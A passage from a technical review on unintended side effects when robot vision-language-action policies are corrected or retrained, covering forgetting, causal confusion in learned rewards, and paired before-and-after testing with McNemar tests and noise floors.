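| Recoveries and all old data | Recomputed | 72.4 | 49.2 | 95.6 |

The two runs in the headline comparison, 28.4% against 72.4%, differ in scaling as well as in their use of the old data. Before training, a program rescales the robot's measurements and movements to a standard range, using statistics from a data set. The 28.4% run kept the original statistics, while the 72.4% run recomputed them from its own training data. Adding the old data made a large difference under either method, raising the result from 28.4% to 61.6% with the original statistics and from 0% to 72.4% with recomputed ones. But with the original statistics, the old data mostly preserved what the policy could already do, and the small gain on the corrected tasks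 is within chance.

Rescaling may also let an update affect other tasks without any change to the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old data contain movements of up to 10 centimetres, so an output of 0.5 means 5 centimetres. If the recoveries contain only movements of up to 4 centimetres, recomputing the scaling makes the same output mean 2 centimetres in every task. This probably contributed to the complete failure of the recoveries-only run with recomputed scaling. The run with the original scaling got worse with more training, falling to 8.4% at 3,000 steps and 2.6% at 5,000.

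The most surprising result is the 0.4% success rate, or one success in 250 attempts, on the tasks that the experts had demonstrated. Karli and Fitzgerald blame the new data for being too narrow. Each recovery starts at a difficult moment partway through a task, whereas each test starts at the beginning. The new data doesn't show how to begin a task, and a robot that can no longer begin never reaches the situations it was trained to recover from. Similarly, a home robot that trained only on getting over the door sill might lose the ability to drive to the door.

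This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training only on new demonstrations that start at the beginning. It also doesn't explain why the corrected tasks suffered more than the others. That may be partly because those tasks were harder to start with. The recoveries also came with the written instructions for those five tasks, so the update probably had the most effect on how the network responded to those instructions.

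### What mixing in old data protects

With the old data and recomputed scaling, success on the five other tasks rose from 87.6% to 95.6% at the best overall of 20 checkpoints. The average across all 20 was 88.3%, so the old data probably preserved these abilities without improving them. The gain on the corrected tasks is more solid, as success on them was 38% or higher at nearly all checkpoints after the first. Even with the old data, stopping at 5,000 steps would have produced a policy worse than the starting one, with an overall success rate of 55.4%.

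Averages over tasks can also hide a lost skill. In the run with all the old data and the original scaling, one of the five other tasks went from 49 successes in 50 attempts to none between two checkpoints, while the remaining four hardly changed. The average over the five fell only from 88.8% to 68.8%. A drop to exactly zero might be a fault in the evaluation, but if it is real, the robot completely lost a skill it had been practising all along.

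Karli and Fitzgerald also tried to limit forgetting without old data. A much lower learning rate preserved 91.2% success on the other tasks, but the corrected tasks only reached 34.4%. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) is a more selective method. It adds the penalty

λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)²

to the training objective, where θ₀ⱼ is the old value of weight j, Fⱼ estimates how much the old behaviour depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the corrected tasks stayed at exactly 32.0%, the rate before training. Both methods prevented forgetting mainly by preventing learning. A weaker penalty at the normal learning rate gave no gradual compromise. The policy still succeeded in 56.6% of attempts after 2,000 steps and in none after 2,500.

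The choice of old data also mattered. Performance on the five uncorrected tasks was 90.0% when the researchers mixed in demonstrations of all ten tasks, without the rest of the original data, and 83.6% when they mixed in demonstrations of only the five corrected tasks. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the evidence is moderate, but it fits the idea that old data mostly protect the behaviour they contain. A manufacturer would therefore need recordings of everything an owner wants to keep, including behaviour that nobody comments on because it works, although old data also preserve unwanted habits.

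### Large models that forget little

Two papers from March 2026 seem more reassuring. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs on one task after another with reinforcement learning, using no data from earlier tasks and no measures against forgetting. In the main experiments, a model with 7 billion weights learned five LIBERO tasks in sequence, with 5,120 or 10,240 practice attempts per task. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

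The researchers measured forgetting as a task's success rate just after the model had learned it, minus its success rate at the end of the sequence. Forgetting averaged 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points on three groups of tasks (a negative number means that old tasks improved). Tasks that the model never practised also improved, by 3 to 6 points. The result held when the researchers changed the lighting, the camera position, the order of tasks and the model itself, and they still found little forgetting after 30 tasks.

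Their training differs from ordinary fine-tuning in two ways. The robot learns from its own attempts, so training raises the probability of actions it actually took when they led to better results than its other attempts. It also uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

Only B and A change, and together they held about 100 million numbers in this case, a small fraction of the full model.

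Forgetting returned when the researchers replaced either reinforcement learning or LoRA. Training on demonstrations instead of with reinforcement learning caused 78.7 points of forgetting, and success on tasks outside the sequence fell from 51.5% to 1.1%. The model's final average implies that it reached more than 90% on the earlier tasks just after training on them, then lost most of that. When reinforcement learning updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, forgetting was 40.9 points. This result is harder to interpret because the figures imply that success on a task was at most about 50% even right after training on it, below the 57% the model started with. The training was therefore damaging performance on the current task too, possibly because it used the same learning rate for all the weights as for LoRA.

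Model size also mattered. The success rate of a small network with 12 million weights started at 66.8% and ended at 13.1%. Its measured forgetting was only 11.4 points because it had learned so little, so a low forgetting score is hard to interpret without the success rates.

The other paper, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), studied imitation learning. Two large VLAs and several small policies learned ten tasks in sequence from demonstrations, while a replay buffer supplied samples from earlier tasks. When the buffer held about 20% of each earlier task's data, one VLA gained 1.6 points on average and the other lost 2.7, while the small policies lost 13 to 25. With 2% of the data, the VLAs lost 10 to 20 points and the small policies 40 to 50. With 0.2%, all the models forgot nearly everything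 from the earlier tasks.

Without any old data, the large models also forgot heavily, losing 56 to 76 points, and EWC barely helped. The resistance to forgetting described in the title therefore depends on retraining on some old examples. Pretraining reduces the number of examples needed, but not to zero.

The same pattern appears in all three VLA studies. This table shows forgetting in percentage points of success, though the studies calculate it slightly differently.

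| Study | Training signal | Old data mixed in | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karli and Fitzgerald | Recoveries from mid-task | None | 31, rising to 84 |
| Karli and Fitzgerald | Recoveries from mid-task | All | −1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Full demonstrations | None | 56 to 76 |
| Liu and colleagues | Full demonstrations | About 20% | −2 to 3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Full demonstrations | None | 79 |
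| Hu and colleagues | Reward, with LoRA | None | −2 to 1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Reward, all weights | None | 41 |

The results are largely consistent. Large models forgot a lot whenever they learned from demonstrations alone, and little when training included enough old data or combined a reward with LoRA. A takeover correction is a demonstration, so a robot that learns from takeovers falls into the first group unless its developers also train it on enough old data. Robots that learn a reward from pushes or preferences may forget less, but these experiments used a correct reward from a simulator, and a reward learned from people can be wrong.

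Liu and colleagues also found that a few steps of fine-tuning restored abilities that seemed lost, so the network must have kept much of the relevant knowledge. This makes a regression easier to repair if someone notices it and still has data for the task, but the robot will fail at the task until it is repaired.

### Distance from the starting policy

Hu and colleagues explain much of their result by how far training moves the policy from where it started. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one state is

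KL(new ‖ old) = Σₐ π_new(a) · log(π_new(a) / π_old(a)).

The divergence becomes large when the new policy often takes actions that the old one almost never took. Suppose the home robot used to pass the shelf slowly with probability 0.01, and demonstrations raise this to 0.99. The divergence is then about 4.5. If the old probability had been 0.3, it would be only 1.1. Training on demonstrations raises the probability of the recorded action however unlikely it was. Reinforcement learning can only reward actions that the robot tries, so at first it mostly changes how often the robot does things it already does. Hu and colleagues base the link between this divergence and forgetting on other researchers' experiments with language models.

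The explanation works best when a task has many acceptable solutions, because practice then tends to find one close to what the robot already does, while a demonstrator may do the task quite differently. It is less reassuring when a person wants one specific change. If the robot has to pass the shelf slowly 99 times in 100, the divergence at the shelf is 4.5 whichever training method is used. People usually correct a robot to get something it would not have done, so some divergence is unavoidable, and the practical question is how much the policy changes elsewhere.

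Distance is not the whole explanation either, because the run without LoRA also learned from the robot's own attempts and still forgot. Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA and the model's size each help limit forgetting. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated how strongly a new task's gradient acts on weights that matter for earlier abilities, and found 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. LoRA changed the weights about a tenth as much as full training did. The changes stayed that small even with much bigger LoRA matrices, and those runs also forgot almost nothing, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having few adjustable numbers. They warn that models that generate continuous movements by gradually removing noise often need tighter limits. Many current robots use such models.

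Developers can also penalise the distance directly. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a VLA with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy learned from demonstrations. They gradually reduced the penalty to zero over the first 300,000 steps. After a million steps, the robot succeeded in 93% of familiar situations, compared with 75% without the penalty. So, unlike the strong EWC penalty in RECALL, a penalty that keeps the robot close to a good policy early on need not prevent learning. But this supports the explanation only indirectly, because they tested the robot in new and familiar conditions of the training task and did not test whether it could still do earlier tasks.

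### Speed and manner of motion

All the VLA results above are success rates. None of these studies reports whether the robots became faster or slower, took different paths or gripped harder after an update. Karli and Fitzgerald acknowledge part of this gap and list smoothness and safety violations among the things future evaluations should measure.

This gap is serious for side effects. The home robot that crosses the living room too slowly still arrives, so its success rate would not change. In the main experiments of Hu and colleagues, an attempt could last up to 512 steps, so a robot that used to finish in 200 steps and now takes 400 would count as having forgotten nothing. Their reward was also the same for gentle and rough successes, so it did not directly preserve the old manner of moving. The policy may still have stayed close enough to its starting point to move as it did before,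 but success rates can't show whether it did. Behavior did change without a change in score in the Pong agents, whose preferred actions kept changing while their scores stayed flat.

The extra measurements would take little extra work, because a simulator already calculates positions, speeds and contact forces, and researchers could record them in the same attempts they use for success rates. They could also calculate the distance between the old and new policies' actions in states unrelated to the correction, much as CHAIN compares actions during training. This would reveal a general slowdown even if the robot still completed every task, but it would miss failures that occur only in situations the old policy never reached.

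## Experiments on learned rewards: when a preference teaches the wrong reason

Hu and colleagues could train their robots with a correct reward from a simulator. A home robot has no such reward, so developers may have to learn one from people's choices between motions. If the learned reward favours something that merely accompanied the preferred motion, training will change the robot's behaviour in a way nobody asked for.

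### From a choice to a reward

Suppose a person watches two recordings of a robot arm clearing a table. In motion A the arm keeps well clear of a wine glass, and in motion B it passes close by. She prefers A because the arm stays farther from the glass. A is also slower, which she doesn't care about.

To keep the arithmetic short, let the reward model's score be r = w₁ × clearance + w₂ × slowness, and let both features be 1 for A and 0 for B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that she picks A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

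P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

To make her choice more probable, a gradient step adds

α · (1 − P) · (Φ(A) − Φ(B))

to the weights, where Φ lists a motion's features and α is the step size. This is the rule for learning from a push with an extra factor, 1 − P, which makes the step small when the model already expected the choice. With both weights at zero, P is 0.5, and a step with α = 1 raises both weights to 0.5. P is now 0.73, and slowness has received exactly as much credit as clearance.

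More training on this choice can't separate the two, because P depends only on the sum of the weights. The rewards below all explain her choice equally well. They differ on another pair of motions, where C is fast and stays away from the glass, while D is slow and passes close to it.

| Weight on clearance | Weight on slowness | Probability of choosing A over B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | C |
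| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | Neither |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | D |
| 3 | −1 | 0.88 | C |

A thousand more choices between slow, clear motions and fast, close ones would leave the same ambiguity. Training that starts with both weights at zero would raise them equally, so the robot would keep clear of the glass and slow down. A single choice of C over D would help a lot. Starting from weights of 0.5 and 0.5, one step adds 0.5 to the first and subtracts 0.5 from the second, which leaves 1 and 0. But she can only make that choice if someone shows her such a pair.

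Researchers call this mistake *causal confusion*: the model relies on something that accompanies the preferred behaviour but is not the reason for the preference.

### Accurate rewards and poor policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies the problem in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to train an expert policy. They then made recordings of varying quality by replacing between none and all of the expert's actions with random ones. In each pair of recordings, they labelled the one with the higher true reward as better, so no human judgement was involved. The largest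 data set contained all 52,326 pairs of 324 recordings, and the reward model's inputs included everything the true reward depended on.

They fitted a reward to these choices and trained a new policy on it. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out choices | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
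| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the policy training was not at fault. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In most recordings, the spoon approached the face from the front, so the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth predicted the choices about as well as the distance did. Unlike the distance, the signed difference keeps "improving" after the spoon passes the mouth.

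Tien and colleagues picked tasks that show the problem, so the table can't be used to estimate how common it is. In another task, which used a simulated running robot, the largest data set produced a reward that ranked the two policies correctly. More data also helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 60.3% with the full set, but it made almost no difference in Itch Scratching. The researchers also trained every policy from scratch, so these failures are not, strictly speaking, side effects of an update. However, the same kind of reward could cause the same failures in a robot that already works.

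### Why test accuracy hides the error

Held-out choices come from the same kind of recordings as the training data, so accuracy on them measures how well the reward ranks motions of that kind. Policy training searches for the motion with the highest score, even if it is unlike anything in the recordings.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true reward in Reacher is −distance and the learned one is −distance + 0.02 × spinning speed. If distances in the recordings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and speeds from 0 to 5, the second term adds at most 0.1. It reverses the ranking only when two motions end about equally far from the target, so the learned reward still ranks about 97% of pairs correctly. But a policy that spins at a speed of 100 gains 2 points, while perfect reaching can gain at most 1, so training on this reward favors spinning over reaching even though the error barely affected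 test accuracy.

The real Reacher policy failed in a similar way. The recordings showed a weak positive correlation between fast joint movement and high reward, and the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. The policy then spun at speeds that the recordings did not contain.

A direct comparison of the rewards supports this explanation. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions on a chosen set of states. On the recordings for Feeding, a reward learned from noisy choices was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136) than one learned from perfect choices (0.165). On the states that the policies reached during training, the reward learned from noisy choices was farther from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130). The differences are small, but they show that a reward can look better on the test data and be worse where it is used.

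### What makes the confusion worse

Irrelevant inputs, or distractors, make a reward model more prone to error. In Reacher, removing joint angles and velocities from the input greatly improved the policy, and the policy did worse the more of them the researchers left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is relevant to the task. So giving the model only relevant features would not prevent every mistake.

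Larger reward networks did not reliably help either. Performance improved steadily with network size only on Feeding with the largest data set, and with little data the larger networks did worse.

A small amount of noise in the choices did a lot of harm. One simulated user chose between motions at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, instead of always picking the better one, which mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. The resulting reward was at least as accurate on held-out choices as one learned from perfect choices, but the policy trained on it was far worse. Accuracy was a poor guide to behaviour even among very accurate rewards, as some with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% that were learned from less data.

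Missing information can be just as harmful. When the reward model's inputs no longer included information about the food, success in Feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view still succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, so the task was possible without that information. This problem is realistic in a home, where a person may prefer one motion because the other made the glasses rattle, while the reward model receives only camera images.

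Repeated feedback did not solve the problem in a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues, although anyone who saw the arm spinning would reject that motion. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten motions from the latest policy, added simulated choices about them to the data, and trained the reward and policy further. Held-out accuracy remained high, but the policy still performed poorly. They also penalised the policy for leaving the states covered by the recordings, but this made the results worse, apparently because the policy training also exploited errors in the network that estimated the penalty.

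### Choosing more informative comparisons

New comparisons help most when they separate features that previously occurred together. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) developed a method for finding such comparisons in a fixed set of recordings and tested it on six small grid-world tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, still water coincides with success. A confused reward would therefore give the agent a high score for standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal usually has the same position or colour during training, but not in the test.

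Their method, IMPEC, trains a reward network that has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. It then repeats three steps:

1. It selects the recording whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty about the weights.
2. It asks a person to compare this recording with others until it has found its place in a ranked list.
3. It derives a preference between the new recording and every other one on the list.

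The third step saves a lot of work. If the list holds 63 recordings of different quality, six well-chosen comparisons are enough to place a new one, and its position then gives a preference between it and each of the 63. The first step is more relevant to causal confusion. In the wine glass example, a reward for clearance and a reward for slowness disagree most about motions that are fast with wide clearance or slow with little clearance, so the method should tend to select those.

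IMPEC had the highest average return on five of the six tasks. On a task that involved crossing a row of lava, its return averaged 17.7 over five training runs, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning, mainly because fewer runs ended up with the spurious goal. The gain was negligible on two tasks, and Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong".

They also warn that the method may be sensitive to noisy answers. One wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place and so produce many wrong preferences, which is a serious weakness given how much damage a little noise did in the 2022 study. The method also depends on what the recordings contain. If the robot never moved quickly while keeping clear of the glass, no choice of comparisons can show that the person would have been happy with such a movement.

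### Asking for the reason

It might be easier to ask the person why she chose A. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that adds a short written reason to each choice. In the main test, a simulated arm has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube is always red when the task is to pick up or pull, and always blue when it is to push or place. The researchers then swap the colours and check whether the reward still favours the motion that handles the larger cube.

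A language model turns the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a list of numbers ψ, and a trainable network turns the motion into another list φ of the same length. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

φ(along) = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ(rest) = φ − φ(along).

The stated reason and everything else about a motion contribute separately to its score. Training requires the reason's contribution alone to explain the person's choice. The stricter version also pushes the other contribution toward the same value for both motions, while a looser version only requires the reason to account for more of the difference than everything else does. A further term limits the reason's share of the total score, since the rest may contain other information that matters for the task.

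The gains were largest with camera images. The table shows the rewards' accuracy after the colour swap when the robot trained on two tasks.

| Task and input | Choices only | Choices and reasons (stricter version) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick, from measured positions, sizes and colours | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Place, from the same measurements | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Pick, from images | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Push, from images | 67.3% | 98.7% |

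An accuracy of 16.7% is far below chance, so that reward must have relied mostly on colour. When the model received images, adding reasons gave an accuracy of at least 96% on all four tasks. The results were less consistent when the model received measurements, and on the pulling task the reasons slightly reduced accuracy. Policies trained on rewards learned with reasons also succeeded more often after the swap than policies whose rewards were learned from choices alone.

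Including the reasons in the data was not enough by itself. A simpler method that trained the model to score the stated reason as an additional task reached only 62.0% accuracy on picking from measurements. Removing ReCouPLe's constraint on the remainder lowered its average accuracy on the two tasks after the swap from 87.2% to 72.6%. ReCouPLe still reached 78.3% on picking when only a quarter of the choices had reasons.

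In these tests, the reason "the cube is larger" appeared in tasks with opposite colours, which probably made size the easiest feature for the network to link to it. The phrase itself doesn't show the network what size looks like, so if the larger cube had been red in every task, the network could have linked the phrase to redness and still fit the data perfectly. Feedback given in a home may not include this kind of variation. If the motions that keep clear of the glass are always slow, a person could give the right reason each time and the model might still connect her words to slowness.

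### When the reason is vague or wrong

Hwang and colleagues generated all their reasons by computer from the true reward. When they tried 16 phrasings, including "the smaller cube is not picked", accuracy on picking rose slightly, to 86.7%. In another set of tasks, the program sometimes gave a secondary reason instead of the main one, as a person might. When background colours were swapped, the looser version was 79.3% and 90.0% accurate on two tasks, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the stricter one. The researchers did not test false reasons, and they acknowledge that real ones may be noisy.

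A vague reason would leave much of the ambiguity unresolved. If the person says that motion A was "safer", the word could refer to its distance from the glass, its lower speed, or both, so the learned reward could still give weight to both features.

A wrong reason could be worse than none. Suppose she remembers A as the slow motion and says she preferred it for that reason, when her real concern was the glass. The stricter version would attribute her choice to slowness and push the motions' scores on everything else, including clearance, toward equality. The reward could then favour a slow motion that passes close to the glass. An incomplete reason causes a milder form of the same problem, because the method treats anything she cares about but doesn't mention in the same way. A stricter method therefore depends more on people knowing and stating their reasons.

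### Judging each quality separately

Another approach is to have people compare motions on separate qualities instead of overall. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FPL, in which people can name the qualities they care about, such as speed or hygiene. For each quality, they choose the better of two recordings or mark the two as equal. In a task where a robot puts toast on a plate, people made 1,477 such judgements about 295 pairs of recordings, using 41 different labels for the qualities.

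One reward model scores each quality separately, so the method never has to add speed and carefulness into one number. In the experiments on real robots, the model receives the video and a question such as "What is the score for speed?", and training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each quality separately. The policy then learns from all the recordings, good and bad, each paired with an instruction that includes its scores. After training, the developers request high scores for the qualities they want and can change the request without retraining.

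The person at the table could say that A was better at avoiding the glass and B was better on speed. Slowness is then no longer needed to explain an overall choice, but moving slowly and avoiding the glass still occur together in the recordings, so the score for avoiding the glass could still depend partly on slowness. If she never mentions speed, the robot has no score for it, and asking it to avoid the glass may well make it move slowly too.

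One simulated experiment tests almost exactly this situation. The robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but all its recordings for that peg were slow, while those for the left-hand peg were both fast and slow. With FPL, the robot placed the nut on the right-hand peg faster than in any recording, while the policy trained on overall preferences did not improve on the recorded speeds. Throughput, which reflects both success and speed, was 1.19 for FPL and at most 0.83 for the other methods. This is good evidence that separate scores can break an accidental link between where a robot puts something and how fast it moves, at least when the data include fast movements to another location.

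### What the 38-point gain measures

The main result is less informative about side effects. On four tasks with a real robot arm, FPL's success rate was on average 38 percentage points higher than the next-best method's. Each method had 20 attempts per task, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But success rates don't measure how often feedback about something else made a robot slower, rougher or less tidy.

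The choice of tasks probably increased the gap too. In one of them, the robot had to put a cube into whichever of three bowls the researchers requested. FPL could follow such requests, while the baselines they compared it with placed the cube almost at random. People's freedom to name their own qualities can't explain the whole gain either, because Torne and colleagues state that they fixed the qualities in advance for three of the four tasks. (Elsewhere they describe the feedback for one of these, folding shorts, as freeform.)

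Some of the researchers' observations do concern how the robot moved. When it learned to set a table from success and failure alone, it put things in the right places but often dropped the plates, whereas FPL also trained it on judgements of carefulness. Over several rounds of table setting with FPL, the robot succeeded more often, and errors in the formality of the layout fell to zero. But these improvements were in qualities that people had judged, and the researchers did not report whether anything else got worse.

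As the robot got better at folding shorts, the feedback also changed. At first people mostly judged whether each fold happened, and later they paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment. They gave less feedback on what was already going well, as did the online workers who trained the virtual dog for MacGlashan and colleagues. FPL keeps the earlier judgements and recordings in its training data, which should help preserve the folds, but it has no comparable record for qualities that nobody named.

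## Before-and-after tests of single repairs: telling a side effect from chance

A robot's results vary from one attempt to the next even when its policy stays the same. Suppose the home robot got over the door sill on 18 of 20 trips last week, but on only 15 of 20 this week, after its owner corrected its speed at the shelf. The correction may have caused the extra failures, or they may be due to chance. Researchers can tell which fairly well in a simulator, where they can run the old and new policies from the same starting conditions as often as they like.

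### How to run the comparison

The test needs a saved copy of the old policy and a list of behaviors to measure that the repair wasn't meant to change. For the shelf robot, these could be its speed on the open floor, trip time, smoothness of acceleration, clearance around furniture, and success on other tasks. It's best to choose the list before looking at any results, because anyone who searches enough measurements afterwards will find one that changed by chance.

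A useful general measure is the average *action distance* between the two policies:

D = average over situations s of ‖π_new(s) − π_old(s)‖.

The program feeds both policies the same recorded camera images and compares their commands. Many VLAs generate actions from random noise, so both policies also need the same noise. If the robot's speed on the open floor fell from 0.3 to 0.2 metres per second, D would be 0.1 there. But a difference that is harmless in one place can leave the robot stuck at the door sill, so researchers also need to run whole tasks.

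A before-and-after test can use *paired seeds*. A seed is a number that determines the simulator's random choices, such as where a cup stands. Running the old and new policies on the same seeds prevents one of them from getting easier starts. Each pair of runs then has one of four outcomes: both policies succeed, both fail, only the new one succeeds (a *fixed* episode), or only the old one does (a *broken* episode). A change in the success rate shows only the difference between the numbers of fixed and broken episodes. A rise from 60 to 65 successes in 100 runs could mean 5 fixed and none broken, or 25 fixed and 20 broken.

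Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, work out how many broken episodes an improvement can afford. Let b be the old success rate, r the share of old successes that survive the change, and s the share of old failures that it fixes. The new success rate is br + (1 − b)s, which is at least as high as the old one when

r ≥ 1 − s(1 − b)/b.

Suppose a change fixes half of all failures. If the robot used to succeed half the time, the change raises its overall success rate as long as it preserves more than 50% of the old successes. If the robot used to succeed 90% of the time, the change has to preserve more than 94% of them. So the better a robot already is, the more side effects matter compared with what the next correction can gain.

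### The exact McNemar test

Pairs in which both policies had the same result say nothing about which policy is better. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the pairs that changed. If the update made no difference to the success rate, each of these pairs would be equally likely to be fixed or broken, like a coin toss. With n changed pairs, of which k went in the less common direction, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

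p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. (If the two counts are equal, p is 1.) Suppose the home robot makes 40 paired trips, with 6 fixed and 1 broken. Then n = 7, k = 1 and p = 2 × (1 + 7)/128 = 0.125. One test in eight would look at least this lopsided by chance, so the usual threshold of 0.05 is not met.

Shen and colleagues used the test on a system in which a second AI model watches an unchanged VLA and can reword its instruction or briefly take over. In 200 pairs of episodes, the system fixed 37 and broke 11, which gives p = 0.00022.

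The test only detects an imbalance between fixed and broken episodes. Twenty of each also gives p = 1, even though twenty episodes that used to succeed now fail. To judge whether that is unusual, researchers have to run the *old* policy again on the same seeds and count how many outcomes change anyway, a number called the *noise floor*.

### Repairing a misread instruction

In the clearest example of such a test, Abbas and Seraj (2026, *Distilling Instructions into Weights*) told a simulated robot arm, controlled by the VLA π0.5, to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl". The arm usually picked up the cube, lifted it a few centimetres and dropped it before reaching the bowl. When they reworded the instruction as "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", the same weights succeeded on 22 of 32 starts instead of 3. The robot had the skill, but it apparently applied "in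 the bowl" only to the banana.

They then changed the weights so that the original wording would work too. They ran the network on six recorded moments at which it was about to drop the cube, once with each wording, and recorded how the outputs of its layers differed. For each layer they calculated a small weight change ΔW that satisfies

K ΔW ≈ V,

where the rows of K are the layer's inputs under the original wording and the rows of V are the differences to reproduce. This takes a single calculation, with no gradient training. Nobody corrected the robot by hand either, so the study doesn't show how far an update from human corrections would spread. It is still a good model for testing one, because the researchers wanted one specific change and could compare everything else before and after.

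On 128 starts that they had not used to develop the edit, success rose from 27 to 106.

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy succeeds | 25 | 2 (broken) |
| Old policy fails | 81 (fixed) | 20 |

With 83 changed pairs, p is 2 × (1 + 83 + 3,403)/2⁸³, or about 7 × 10⁻²². An equally large change to the weights in random directions had no such effect, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to what it does. The policy with the random change scored 9 of 64, compared with 13 of 64 for the old policy, a difference well within chance.

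Abbas and Seraj also ran the edited policy on 15 other tasks. Picking up a pair of eyeglasses improved from 22 to 44 successes in 64 attempts, and putting a cube to the left of a bowl improved from 8 to 36 in 64. They had not predicted either side effect. Putting the cube to the right of the bowl stayed at 0 of 32. The researchers suspect that the edit strengthens the link between the object in the gripper and its destination, but they haven't tested this.

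They found no significant difference on the remaining 13 tasks. In four of these, the old policy had failed at every start, so the new policy could not do worse. In the other nine, the old policy had succeeded 118 times, and 37 of those successes became failures under the new policy. Across all 13 tasks, 48 failures also became successes, and much of this change in both directions would have happened without any edit.

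### The noise floor

One of the 13 tasks was to put a box of butter on a box of raisins. The old policy succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts and the edited one in 10, with four broken episodes and none fixed. When Abbas and Seraj reran the old policy on the same 16 seeds, it succeeded only 8 times, with six broken episodes and none fixed. The McNemar test gives p = 2/2⁶ = 0.031 for this rerun, which would count as significant evidence that the policy had got worse, even though its weights had not changed.

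Across the comparisons, rerunning unchanged weights flipped roughly a third of the paired outcomes. The rate was 28% for two runs of one edited policy, 38% for the butter task, and 45% to 58% in three reruns of a block-stacking task from a companion study. The cause has not been established. The companion study found that the first camera images could differ between runs with the same seed, perhaps because the simulator's GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. The policy also executes 15 steps of movement at a time, so a tiny difference can grow into a missed grasp before the policy receives a new image.

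With this much noise, a failure after the update doesn't prove that the update caused it, because the old policy might also have failed on a second attempt. In the main test, the updated policy failed on only 2 of the 27 starts where the old policy had succeeded. If outcomes in repeated runs were completely unrelated, a policy that succeeds 83% of the time would have failed on about five of those 27 starts.

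Noise also determines how many runs a test needs. If about 30% of pairs change by chance, a test of n pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a change in success rate of about 2.8 × √(0.3/n).

| Pairs | Smallest change likely to be detected |
|---|---|
| 16 | 38 percentage points |
| 32 | 27 |
| 64 | 19 |
| 128 | 14 |
| 256 | 10 |

Most of the 13 tasks had 32 pairs and three had 16. On a task with typical noise, "no harm detected" therefore means the success rate probably didn't fall by a quarter or more, but a drop of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

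Other simulators are much more repeatable. Shen and colleagues tested two VLAs with and without a second model that could intervene. When it didn't intervene, successful runs ended on exactly the same step as the runs without it. So researchers have to measure the noise floor for each setup. It is probably higher on a physical robot, since nobody can put a cup back in precisely the same place under the same light.

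Even tests in a repeatable simulator need a control run. Shen and colleagues ran the VLA without the second model but repeated the original instruction every 160 steps. The total hardly changed, at 113 successes compared with 115. But this control also succeeded from nine of the ten starts that the full system had fixed without rewording the instruction or taking over, so Shen and colleagues did not credit the second model with any of those ten.

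### Did the repaired robot become faster?

Successful attempts at the cube-and-banana task took an average of 412 steps (about 27 seconds) before the edit and 300 steps (about 20 seconds) after it. Nobody had asked for a faster robot, so this might look like a side effect.

The repair itself probably explains most of the difference in finishing time, because a robot that keeps hold of the cube finishes sooner even if its arm moves no faster. On the 81 fixed starts, the old policy dropped the cube outside the bowl 75 times, while the new one did so 15 times and recovered. Some of the old policy's successes probably also involved dropping the cube and fetching it again.

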